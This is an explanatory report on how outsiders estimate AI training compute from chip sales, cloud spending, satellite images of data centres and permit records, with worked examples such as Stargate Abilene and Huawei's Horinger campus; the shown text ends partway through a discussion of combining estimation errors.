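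Epoch AI therefore combines performance with evidence about the developer's hardware. It did not impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because the model came out later than those in the calibration and the result would probably have been too high. It still listed the model as above 10^25 FLOP, because it performs at least as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro and Google has the chips for a run of that size. The GPT-5 case weakens the argument from performance, so the conclusion depends mainly on the chips. Epoch AI used similar reasoning for video models, which have no standard benchmarks. Users preferred OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 to Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, and OpenAI and Google both had more than enough computing power. The list had 33 models above the threshold and another 22 that Epoch AI thought were below it but could not rule out.

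## What do chip sales and company spending show?

Epoch AI could list Gemini 2.0 Pro as a run above 10^25 FLOP because it had a fair idea of how many chips Google owned. Outsiders rely mostly on company accounts to estimate how many AI chips exist, who owns them and who uses them. Chip makers report their revenue every quarter, and the finances of private AI companies often leak to the press. The number of chips a developer has limits how large its training run could have been.

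### From revenue to a count of chips

Chip companies rarely publish the number of AI chips they sell. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is a public database of estimates, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for it describes the basic calculation:

chips sold = revenue from the chip ÷ average price

Nvidia, the largest seller, reports its revenue from AI computing hardware each quarter but doesn't consistently break it down by type of chip. Epoch AI estimates the split partly from remarks Nvidia's executives make to investors. For example, they said that Blackwell, the generation after the H100, brought in nearly 70 per cent of this revenue in the quarter to April 2025.

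Chip prices are harder to establish. In March 2024 CNBC reported that analysts generally put the H100 at $25,000 to $40,000. Six months later, after Nvidia had cut its prices, the research firm SemiAnalysis put it at $20,000 to $23,000. Estimates also vary because some buyers pay for a bare chip and others for a complete server. Epoch AI assumes $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024, and a given revenue figure implies 28 per cent more chips sold at the low end of that range than at the high end.

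In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave shipment figures that outsiders could use to check the method. He said that by October the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the H100's generation, and 3 million Blackwells, excluding China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is 8 per cent too high for Hopper and 15 per cent too low for Blackwell. If each Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100s, the errors partly cancel and the model's total is about 7 per cent too low.

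Sales of Google's own AI chip, the TPU, take more steps to estimate. Google designs the TPU and buys it from the chip company Broadcom, which handles production. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips and networking products in 2025. Roughly 65 per cent of that came from custom chips such as the TPU, and Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion to Google. Neither company publishes the price of a TPU, so Epoch AI estimates what one costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit. The seventh-generation TPU costs about $5,000 to make, and a profit margin of around 60 per cent gives a price of about $12,000. Other estimates run from $8,000 to $13,000.

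Google also buys cheaper TPUs. Its $12 billion would have bought a million seventh-generation chips, or nearly three million sixth-generation chips at $4,100 each. Google doesn't publish how many of each generation it buys, and Epoch AI's estimate relies heavily on conversations with specialists.

Chips differ widely in speed, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose by about 65 per cent in one quarter, while their combined peak speed doubled because more of them were powerful new models. Peak speed doesn't account for a chip's memory or its links to other chips, so two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents can perform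 quite differently.

Most of Epoch AI's 90 per cent intervals for chip sales extend about a factor of 1.5 above and below the estimate. An interval that wide would put the TPU figure between 1.3 and 3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI has the least confidence in its estimates for Trainium, Amazon's chip. Its first estimate, in early January 2026, was that Amazon had 2.5 million second-generation Trainium chips. It based this on the data centres Amazon had built for Anthropic and on analysts' reports. In February Amazon said it had 1.4 million, so the estimate was too high by a factor of about 1.8.

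### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

Nvidia tells investors that its largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but it doesn't give each customer's share. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of chip owners starts from financial analysts' estimates of these shares and adjusts them to fit Nvidia's totals and the customers' capital spending. Its estimates for 2025 are about 21 per cent for Microsoft, 13 for Meta, 9 each for Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8 for Oracle.

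Estimates of how many chips a single company owns can be far off. In January 2024, Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year. The research firm Omdia later estimated that Meta had bought 224,000 Nvidia chips. Meta never confirmed whether it carried out the plan, so outsiders can't tell which number is closer to the true total.

Estimates are much better when a company publishes more. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported 250,000 of them at the end of 2024. It has since reported only its electrical capacity, from which Epoch AI estimated how the fleet grew in 2025. At typical rental prices, that fleet should have earned about $4.9 billion over the year, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

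The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts those chips as belonging to the cloud companies. Ownership figures can therefore greatly understate how much compute a developer has for training.

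Chip ownership is also a poor guide to how much compute AI labs inside larger companies have. Google DeepMind shares Google's chips with search, advertising and outside cloud customers, and Google doesn't say how it divides them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), DeepMind had between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

### Chinese production and smuggling

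Huawei makes China's leading AI chips, the Ascend 910B and the newer 910C, but there is little public evidence of how many it makes. Epoch AI takes its numbers from other analysts, who disagree. The last column of the table converts each 2025 count to H100-equivalents, using the rates implied by Epoch AI's own figures, about 0.35 for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C.

| Source | 910B chips | 910C chips | H100-equivalents |
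|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | about 550,000 |
| Bernstein, a stockbroker | 350,000 | 350,000 | about 390,000 |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 of both types together | | about 150,000 at most |
| Epoch AI's best estimate | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |

Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents. Bernstein's count is below that range and the Commerce Department's is far below it, so the interval's accuracy depends on Epoch AI's decision to trust SemiAnalysis, which publishes the most detail. The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, whereas Huawei long relied on imported processor dies and memory.

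The figures for 2024 are no more certain. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* used a reported 200,000 910B chips for that year, but its sales database now lists about 400,000. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer, is easier to track because it is listed in Shanghai and publishes an annual report. It sold 117,436 chips in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates from its revenue that about 110,000 were AI chips for data centres, equivalent to only about 29,000 H100s.

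Smuggled chips are the largest unknown. American export rules barred Nvidia's best chips from China for years, and smugglers met some of the demand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, close to the bottom of the range. The rest of the estimate is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

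Judging from the proportions that Epoch AI gives, China acquired roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal purchase or domestic production. Smuggled chips would then make up from a fifth to more than half of the country's total, so an inspector who relied on official sales could miss half of China's computing capacity.

Other evidence is consistent with smuggling on this scale but doesn't narrow the range much. Researchers working with CNAS (2025), an American think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The stock that sellers claimed implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though the researchers warn that such data is probably unreliable. China's customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of matching exports. At the ordinary server price of about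 $35,000 per H100, the $3.2 billion difference would have bought around 90,000 chips, though smuggled chips presumably cost more.

### From bills to chips

A developer that rents its chips pays for every hour, so its spending is evidence of the size of its fleet:

chips in use = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per chip-hour × 8,760 hours)

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates Anthropic's computing capacity from its cloud spending. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the company spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Epoch AI infers from that growth that Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $3.6 billion a year at the end of 2024. It assumes a price of $1.95 per hour for an H100-equivalent, which is below the market rate because large customers get discounts. The result is 209,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent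 interval of 145,000 to 298,000.

OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives an estimate of 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the electrical capacity it has disclosed gives 1.74 million. For a year earlier, the same methods give 506,000 and 384,000. The closer agreement in 2025 is encouraging, but both estimates presumably start from figures that came from inside OpenAI.

The evidence on Anthropic's 2025 fleet is less consistent. Anthropic spent about 42 per cent as much as OpenAI that year, yet OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's electrical capacity. The memo could be biased because it describes a competitor. Both figures could also be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or if its chips were cheaper to rent.

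Accounting rules make comparison even harder. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic pays for the computing and books all the revenue. Until 2026, when a customer used an OpenAI model through Microsoft, OpenAI booked only a fifth of the revenue and did not pay for the computing. So the same kind of work appeared in Anthropic's bills but not in OpenAI's. Epoch AI thinks its estimates could change by 10 to 25 per cent depending on whether it counts this work.

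In November 2026, Josh You estimated in Epoch AI's *Publications* that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. It had spent $433 million in all of 2023. At Epoch AI's 2024 range of $1.50 to $2.50 per H100-equivalent hour, $10 billion would pay for 1.8 to 3 million H100-equivalents running all quarter. The number of H100-equivalents could be lower, because "infrastructure" may include more than chip rental, or higher, because newer chips tend to cost less for the same peak speed.

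### Why a fleet gives only a ceiling

A developer also uses its chip fleet to serve users, run experiments and train other models, so a single training run must have used less compute than the whole fleet could have supplied in that time.

Take Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI defines these by 8-bit speed, but for most chips the ratio to an H100 is the same in 16-bit, so the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second can serve for the whole fleet. If every chip had worked on one model for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation, the total would have been:

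1.74 million × 989 trillion × 7.8 million × 0.4 ≈ 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP

Using Epoch AI's interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million for the fleet, this ceiling is between 3.9 × 10^27 and 6.7 × 10^27. Even the low end is nearly nine times the top of the range for Grok 4, 4.4 × 10^26.

Subtracting the compute OpenAI uses for other purposes lowers the upper limit on its training compute, but nobody outside the company knows by how much. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, cites an Epoch AI estimate that about a quarter of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending went to inference. The essay argues that the share is now close to half, if not higher.

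| Use of the fleet over 90 days | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Everything on one training run | 5.4 × 10^27 |
| A quarter on inference, the rest on one run | 4.0 × 10^27 |
| Half on inference, the rest on one run | 2.7 × 10^27 |

Experiments and other models would take much of the spending left after inference. If OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and a quarter of it served users, about $5.1 billion was left for research and training. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-4.5, released early the next year, cost $200 million to train, or 4 per cent of the $5.1 billion. OpenAI could have paid for several runs of that size and still had most of the money for other work. An upper limit based on spending could therefore be 25 times too high for a single run, even after subtracting inference.

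Public data rarely allows a better split between research computing and other uses. Epoch AI has separated the two at only three companies: Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. For Anthropic, it had to rely on The Information's reporting, which included the company's own "optimistic" projections for 2025.

A ceiling is more useful when the developer is small, because it can show that a large run was impossible. At 40 per cent utilisation, a developer would need about 3,250 H100s to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. A developer with 1,000 could not have crossed it in that time, but could have done so in a year, when about 800 would be enough. To rule out a large run, an outsider therefore has to know how long the chips were available and whether the developer rented any more.

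### The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek reported that it trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, and outside analysts have claimed that the company has tens of thousands of advanced chips. Both can be true, because the first number counts the chips used for one run and the second counts all the chips the company has. Some readers nevertheless took the analysts' claims as evidence that DeepSeek had lied about the run. At 2.788 million chip-hours, the run would have taken about 57 days on 2,048 chips. If DeepSeek had 20,000 H800s, for example, they would provide 175 million chip-hours in a year, and the run would have used 1.6 per cent of that total.

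The rental and purchase costs also differ widely because they cover different things. The declared 2.788 million chip-hours cover only the final run and cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Buying 20,000 H800s would cost $500 million to $700 million at the $25,000 to $35,000 apiece that Epoch AI assumes. A larger fleet would mostly have gone to the research before the final run, so the rental bill is not the cost of building a company that could match DeepSeek.

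A large fleet doesn't show that the declared compute figure is false. Over 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, 20,000 H800s could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, 19 times the pre-training total for DeepSeek-V3. The best evidence on the declared figure is still how well the reported hours fit the published model.

A Chinese company's fleet of 20,000 H100-equivalents would not prove smuggling. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China until October 2023, and Epoch AI's median estimate of all its official sales there since 2022 is about 400,000 H100-equivalents. The fleet would be 5 per cent of that total.

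DeepSeek's stock of Nvidia chips may no longer be the right thing to count. According to Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, press reports have widely described DeepSeek as training on Huawei's Ascend chips, but its model cards and technical reports don't mention this. Some Chinese companies also reportedly rent American chips in data centres abroad, which American export rules still allowed in early 2026. Epoch AI's ownership figures would assign those chips to the foreign companies that own them.

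## What do satellite images and power records show about a data centre?

Company accounts give a rough idea of how many chips a company owns or rents, but not of where the chips are. Outsiders can look at buildings to find out. Nearly all the electricity that AI chips draw turns into heat, which the operator has to remove from the building using large equipment that usually stands outdoors. Outsiders who can measure this equipment can estimate the site's IT power, the electrical power its computing equipment can draw. Epoch AI does this for a public database of AI data centres, and checks the results against permits and company statements where it can.

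### Finding a site and dating it

Epoch AI usually first hears of a site from the news, a company announcement, social media or someone else's database. Its researchers learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from The New York Times, for example. They knew only the county, so they searched satellite images of it for freshly cleared land. They found a large cleared area with new buildings that matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. They also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in an Ohio business park.

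Finding a data centre is much harder without a lead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, whose author helped annotate images for Epoch AI's database, warns that even a very large one may look too generic to find from scratch.

From above, a data centre's main building is a big box with a flat, pale roof, like a warehouse. Epoch AI distinguishes the two by the equipment on and around the building. Cooling units are rectangles with fans on top, on the roof or beside the walls. Backup generators are plain boxes without fans, in a row along the building. A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States, it is usually an open grey slab covered with metal frames and cables, but in China and the Gulf states, operators often put it indoors. A large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably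 a warehouse.

Analysts then use older images to work out when construction started and how far it has got. The European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the same places often, and anyone can download the images for free. Each pixel covers 10 metres, which is enough to see land clearing and new roofs. Counting fans requires images with pixels of about 30 centimetres or less, which cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each. Clouds can hide a site for long periods in rainy regions.

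Images can't show the servers inside, so analysts have to infer when a building starts operating. For the first building at Google's Omaha site, Epoch AI assumed that operation began six months after the roof was finished, by which time the equipment outside had looked complete for five months.

Dated images can also show that a company's announcement is wrong. In October 2024 Khazna, a data centre builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100-megawatt (MW) site in Ajman, to be running by the third quarter of 2025. On 21 April 2025 it said the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and that the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The same announcement moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, which fits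 the images much better than the original date.

### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI fitted curves to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products. The curves relate a unit's cooling capacity to features that an analyst can measure in an image, such as the number and diameter of its fans and its floor space. Each type of equipment needs its own curve. A cooling tower removes heat by evaporating water and has a few very large fans, while an air-cooled chiller is a box with many small ones.

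The analyst multiplies the capacity of one unit by the number of units, then converts the total to power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling system also removes heat from lights and power supplies, so its capacity is somewhat higher than the IT power. The cooling overhead corrects for this difference. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others, unless it has better evidence for a particular site. Google's average PUE for 2025 was 1.09, but the peak is higher because cooling takes more electricity on hot days.

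One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. For these, Epoch AI's model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document puts the towers' capacity at 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's usual conversion, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, and one ton removes 4,396 watts of heat:

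144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 MW

The model's result is within 1 per cent of the permit figure, which is strong evidence for the curve, at least for this type of tower, but weaker evidence for the IT power. The cooling overhead is between 1 and the peak PUE of 1.2, so the formula would put the building's IT power between 175 and 210 MW. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists only 79 MW for each building. An outsider with only the image and the formula would therefore have overestimated the IT power by a factor of more than 2. Google may have installed spare towers, or the towers may cool other equipment.

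When Epoch AI knows how many chips a building holds, it can calculate the IT power without the cooling model:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI trusts this method more than the cooling model, but operators rarely publish a chip count for a single site, so the method serves mostly as a check.

### What power records add

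There are public documents about American data centres because operators need permission to build and have to arrange a power supply. Local governments put many of these files online, and Epoch AI uses AI tools to search them.

Air-quality permits are among the most useful records. Diesel generators pollute when they run, so a data centre with diesel backup normally needs a permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough backup to cover the site's peak power, and in that case the generators' combined capacity gives an estimate of that peak. At the largest AI sites, though, backup increasingly covers only part of the peak, so this estimate would be too low.

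Gas turbines that generate power on site need an air permit too, and the applications often include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. But turbines may supply only part of a site's power. At Stargate Abilene, the Texas data centre that Crusoe built and OpenAI uses, the permit documents list an initial turbine capacity of 360 MW, according to Cleanview, a company that tracks energy and data centre projects. The site also draws power from the grid, and Epoch AI estimates its total power at nearly 1.2 gigawatts (GW), over three times the turbine capacity.

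An operator's permits don't always match what it has installed. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI could get permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. In July it obtained approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

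Utilities sometimes publish the power they supply. In 2024 the Memphis utility marked two of Colossus's substations on a satellite image and gave their capacities as 8 MW and 150 MW. A third substation, which appears in later images, is about as large as the 150 MW one, so an analyst would guess that it also supplies about 150 MW. In May 2025 the utility said that xAI was receiving 150 MW and had asked for another 150 MW, which supports that guess. The total would be 300 MW. Epoch AI's cooling calculations for the same site gave a much less precise range, about 200 to 500 MW.

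Grid operators, which balance electricity supply and demand across whole regions, announce large new customers. In 2024 MISO, the operator for much of the central United States, listed several, many of them data centres. Such announcements can reveal a project early, but they describe only plans. Local tax agreements can also help, because a company normally has to describe what it will build in return for paying less tax. Epoch AI used one for Crusoe's Goodnight data centre in Texas.

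Construction can fall behind the dates in permits, and developers can pause planned phases. Building permits for the third and fourth buildings at Abilene gave a completion date of March 2026, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026), but in June Crusoe said the buildings were not yet online. In Wisconsin, Microsoft paused work on the second phase of its Fairwater data centre in January 2025.

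Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to tell when a data centre has started up and what cooling and power equipment it has. Satellites may soon be able to do some of this. In March 2026, SatVu launched a thermal satellite that can distinguish features about 3.5 metres across. The Federation of American Scientists expects that to be enough to detect heat from data halls, chillers and substations, but did not test this in its study.

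### Six estimates for one building

Stargate Abilene, which has eight buildings, is one of the best-documented data centre sites. Epoch AI has six estimates of the total power of each building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some are direct reports of the capacity, and others come from its own cooling and chip models. Epoch AI settled on 147 MW as the most trustworthy.

The six sources' estimates differ by at most a factor of 1.4, which is close agreement for this field. But the sources are probably not fully independent. Crusoe published both the site's power capacity and its chip count, so a chip-based estimate that used Crusoe's count would share any error in Crusoe's records.

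Later evidence supports Epoch AI's estimate of 147 MW per building. In September 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, told investors that six of the eight buildings, representing 618 MW, had been delivered to the customer. That is 103 MW per building, the same IT power that Crusoe had reported earlier. The estimate is 1.43 times this figure, close to the PUE of 1.4 that Epoch AI assumes for most operators.

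Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) uses a different mix of evidence to date each pair of buildings:

| Buildings | Estimated start of full operation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 September 2025 | Crusoe's announcement that the first phase was live, and an image with cars parked neatly outside |
| 2 | 24 December 2025 | Completion date in a state filing, consistent with images |
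| 3 and 4 | 23 May 2026 | Looked complete in March, but in April Oracle reported only 200 MW in operation |
| 5 and 6 | 10 September 2026 | Oracle's statement to investors |
| 7 and 8 | 1 November 2026 | Extrapolation from how long building 3 took |

These dates can be wrong by weeks or months. Epoch AI's date of 23 May for buildings 3 and 4 appears to be too early, because Crusoe said they were still offline in June. The date for buildings 7 and 8 is a projection, since Oracle gave no date.

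Forecasts are less accurate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast that Abilene would reach 1 GW of total power in July 2026. That takes seven buildings at 147 MW each, but only four were running at the end of July, totalling about 590 MW, so the site reached 1 GW around November at the earliest.

When a site grows this fast, an error in the date can matter as much as an error in the power. Abilene's IT power doubled from 412 to 824 MW between late July and the start of November. An analyst who knew the exact power of each building but dated the last four buildings three months too early would have overestimated the site's August capacity by a factor of 2.

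### How accurate is the cooling model?

Epoch AI could check its model against a known cooling capacity in only two cases, and the model's estimates were nearly perfect in both. For other sites, it compared the model's output with a reference value, such as the IT power it had calculated from a chip count, and the output was between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference.

Those figures probably overstate the model's accuracy. The largest error was higher at first, and Epoch AI then tuned the model, partly on the same reference data. The error could therefore be larger at a new site. Some of the reference values are also estimates.

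In general, Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Manufacturers' specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of 2, because the heat a cooling unit removes depends on how the operator runs it, and an image doesn't show how fast the fans turn. Even so, the power of a known site is easier to estimate than the size of a closed model.

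Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower curve to Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW, more than the total for all eight buildings at Abilene and unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers, which pass heat to the air without evaporating water. Epoch AI caught the error because the estimate was far too high. If the mistake had only doubled the estimate for a medium-sized building, the result would have looked plausible.

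The cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centres because they have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one of these buildings can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space, but Amazon is too large to leave out. Its site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, is the second-largest in the database by IT power, according to Epoch AI's *data centers* page. For Amazon's standard buildings, analysts therefore need other evidence, such as permits and company statements.

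Even an exact figure for IT power would show a data centre's capacity rather than the power it uses. The same page estimates that data centres draw 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity on average, because equipment sits idle or needs maintenance. Images don't show who is renting the chips or what the site was used for.

### Horinger: an estimate without permits

American sites are unusually easy to study because so many records are public. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, China, is a better test of what images can show without such records. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) relies on satellite images, the cooling model, company statements and estimates of the chips Huawei had available.

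Huawei's Horinger campus has three zones, and builders began clearing all of them in October 2023. The western and southern zones later got cooling equipment on the scale that AI chips need. The northern zone did not, so Epoch AI leaves it out of the AI total. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei's documents also describe servers designed mainly for training and running large models.

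The researchers looked closely at the fans to find out which buildings were working. A satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured fringes in the image that a stationary one doesn't. They found these fringes on the first building in June 2025, and in March 2026 they saw water vapour over some of its towers. Another building had its towers by then, but there was no vapour and a crane was still overhead. They did not count it as operational until May, when its fans were turning and cars were parked outside. By August they counted three operational buildings.

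Chinese officials also publish some information. A local government notice reported that a fourth building had passed a completion check in September 2026. Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing servers and expects the building to open in December.

Cottier and Bye estimate the campus's IT power at up to 286 MW. Epoch AI checked this against the capacity of the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW), according to *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* on the Spanish technology site Xataka. The three numbers are within a factor of 1.3 of one another. But if the substation has to supply the whole site, cooling and other overheads would leave only about 220 to 250 MW for the computers, and the cooling-based estimate of 286 MW would be somewhat high.

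Epoch AI's listing gives much lower figures, 170 MW for the three working buildings and 216 MW once the fourth opens, because it adjusts for empty racks. About 76 per cent of racks in the Horinger New Area, the wider development zone, are reportedly occupied, and 76 per cent of 286 MW is about 217 MW. This adjustment is the weakest part of the estimate because the 76 per cent is for the whole zone. Huawei's buildings may be fuller or emptier than their neighbours, and satellite images cannot show which. If they were full, the IT power of the four buildings would be a third higher than the listed figure.

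The estimate is still precise enough for some comparisons. According to the listing, the three working buildings have an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 1.5 million for Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's database. Colossus 2 would still be larger even with an error of a factor of 2, or even 5.

### Coverage

Epoch AI's database started in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15 per cent of the H100-equivalents that chip makers had delivered worldwide. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites, which held an estimated 44 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. The estimate for 3 December 2026 is 46 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

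The interval is so wide because the share is one estimate divided by another, and errors in either change the result. Epoch AI adds up the computing capacity of the sites it lists and divides by the total from its chip sales database. If the true share is near the bottom of the interval, the missing sites hold more than twice as much compute as the listed ones.

Some of the missing compute is at known sites. Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024 and prioritises the largest sites. It acknowledges that the many data centres under 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute.

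Small sites matter to regulators because a training run can cross a legal threshold without a large one. Each building at Abilene holds roughly 127,000 H100-equivalents on 103 MW of IT power. At that ratio, the roughly 3,250 H100s that could reach the European threshold in 90 days would need less than 3 MW. A run at the American threshold would need about 26 MW, a quarter of one Abilene building. A small data centre can fit inside an ordinary commercial building and may have no distinctive equipment outside.

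Epoch AI's coverage is uneven between countries. Most of the sites it lists are in the United States, though it now accepts smaller sites abroad to correct this. Its Chinese sites include a campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, with 221 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) names ByteDance only as the possible owner and user of the chips there.

Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's total data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. They tracked more than 1,000 facilities for SemiAnalysis and put the total at over 24 GW. Horinger and Ulanqab together have less than 2 per cent of that. The comparison is rough because the 24 GW covers data centres of every kind, many of which presumably hold few AI chips. Nobody has published a count of how many do.

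## How do you get from a data centre to one training run?

The IT power of a data centre limits how many chips can run there. To use the chip formula for training compute, you also need to know the type of chip, how many were used to train the model, how long the run lasted and the utilisation. Satellite images and permits reveal little about most of these.

### A 100 MW example

Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power and holds only H100s. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kW, or 1.275 kW per chip, and Epoch AI adds 14 per cent for the computing equipment outside the servers. The site then holds:

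100,000 kW ÷ (1.275 kW × 1.14) ≈ 69,000 H100s

Suppose all of them train one model for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 35 per cent of their 16-bit peak speed, the utilisation implied by Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 405B. The total is:

69,000 × 989 trillion × 7.8 million × 0.35 ≈ 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about five times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B and nearly twice the US threshold. At the same rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 54 MW and a run of 10^25 FLOP about 5 MW. The newer chips at Abilene would need roughly half as much power. Surveys can easily miss sites this small.

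Meta's engineers have published figures that allow a check on the chip count. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe how the company planned a site with 150 MW of IT power. The planning table lists 108,000 H100s for the site, close to the 103,000 that the formula gives. Meta allows less power per chip for the server racks than the formula does, about 1.1 kW, but sets aside more for other equipment. The lower rack figure is plausible because servers rarely draw their full rated power. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests in which an eight-H100 server peaked at 8.4 kW, 18 per cent below its rating.

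Meta installed about 83,000 GB200s at the site instead of H100s. It projected that each GB200, a newer Nvidia chip, would do 2.4 times as much pre-training work as an H100. Under Meta's plan, the same building with the same power would do 1.9 times as much work as it would have with H100s. The engineers also chose to run each chip at 960 watts instead of its maximum of 1,200, which let them plan for 86,000 chips instead of 74,000 and raised the site's expected output by about 11 per cent. An outsider could not have learned about these choices from the site's power alone, even with an exact measurement.

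### How the errors combine

The error factor varies widely between steps of the calculation. The table gives a plausible range for each input, treated as a 90 per cent interval. The error factor is the most that the range's geometric midpoint could be wrong by if the true value lies within the range.

| Input | Range | Error factor | Share of combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | Estimate from images and records | 1.5 | 8% |
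| Chip type | H100 to GB200 | 1.4 | 5% |
| Share of the site used for the run | 10 to 100% | 3.2 | 58% |
| Length of the run | 45 to 180 days | 2 | 21% |
| Utilisation | 30 to 50% | 1.3 | 3% |
| Number format | 16-bit or 8-bit peak speed | 1.4 | 5% |

The uncertainty factor for IT power is Epoch AI's 1.4, widened from 80 to 90 per cent confidence. Epoch AI infers the chip type from the chips the site's owner was acquiring, assuming that they go into use about three months after sale. A guess midway between the H100 and the GB200 would be off by a factor of at most 1.4, but older chips or chips from another maker could widen the range.

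The two largest factors, the length of the run and the share of the site it uses, are judgements. Epoch AI gives a typical range for utilisation but none for run length. The runs for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 took about 78 and 57 days, both within 45 to 180 days. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) gives a range of several days to several months for training workloads. There is even less evidence for the share of the site, and 10 per cent is a guess at the smallest share of a large site that a developer would give to an important model.

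If every error went the same way, the factors would multiply to about 25. That is very unlikely if the errors are independent, because some would be too high and others too low. For independent errors, an analyst takes the logarithm of each factor, squares it, adds up the squares, takes the square root of the sum and converts back:

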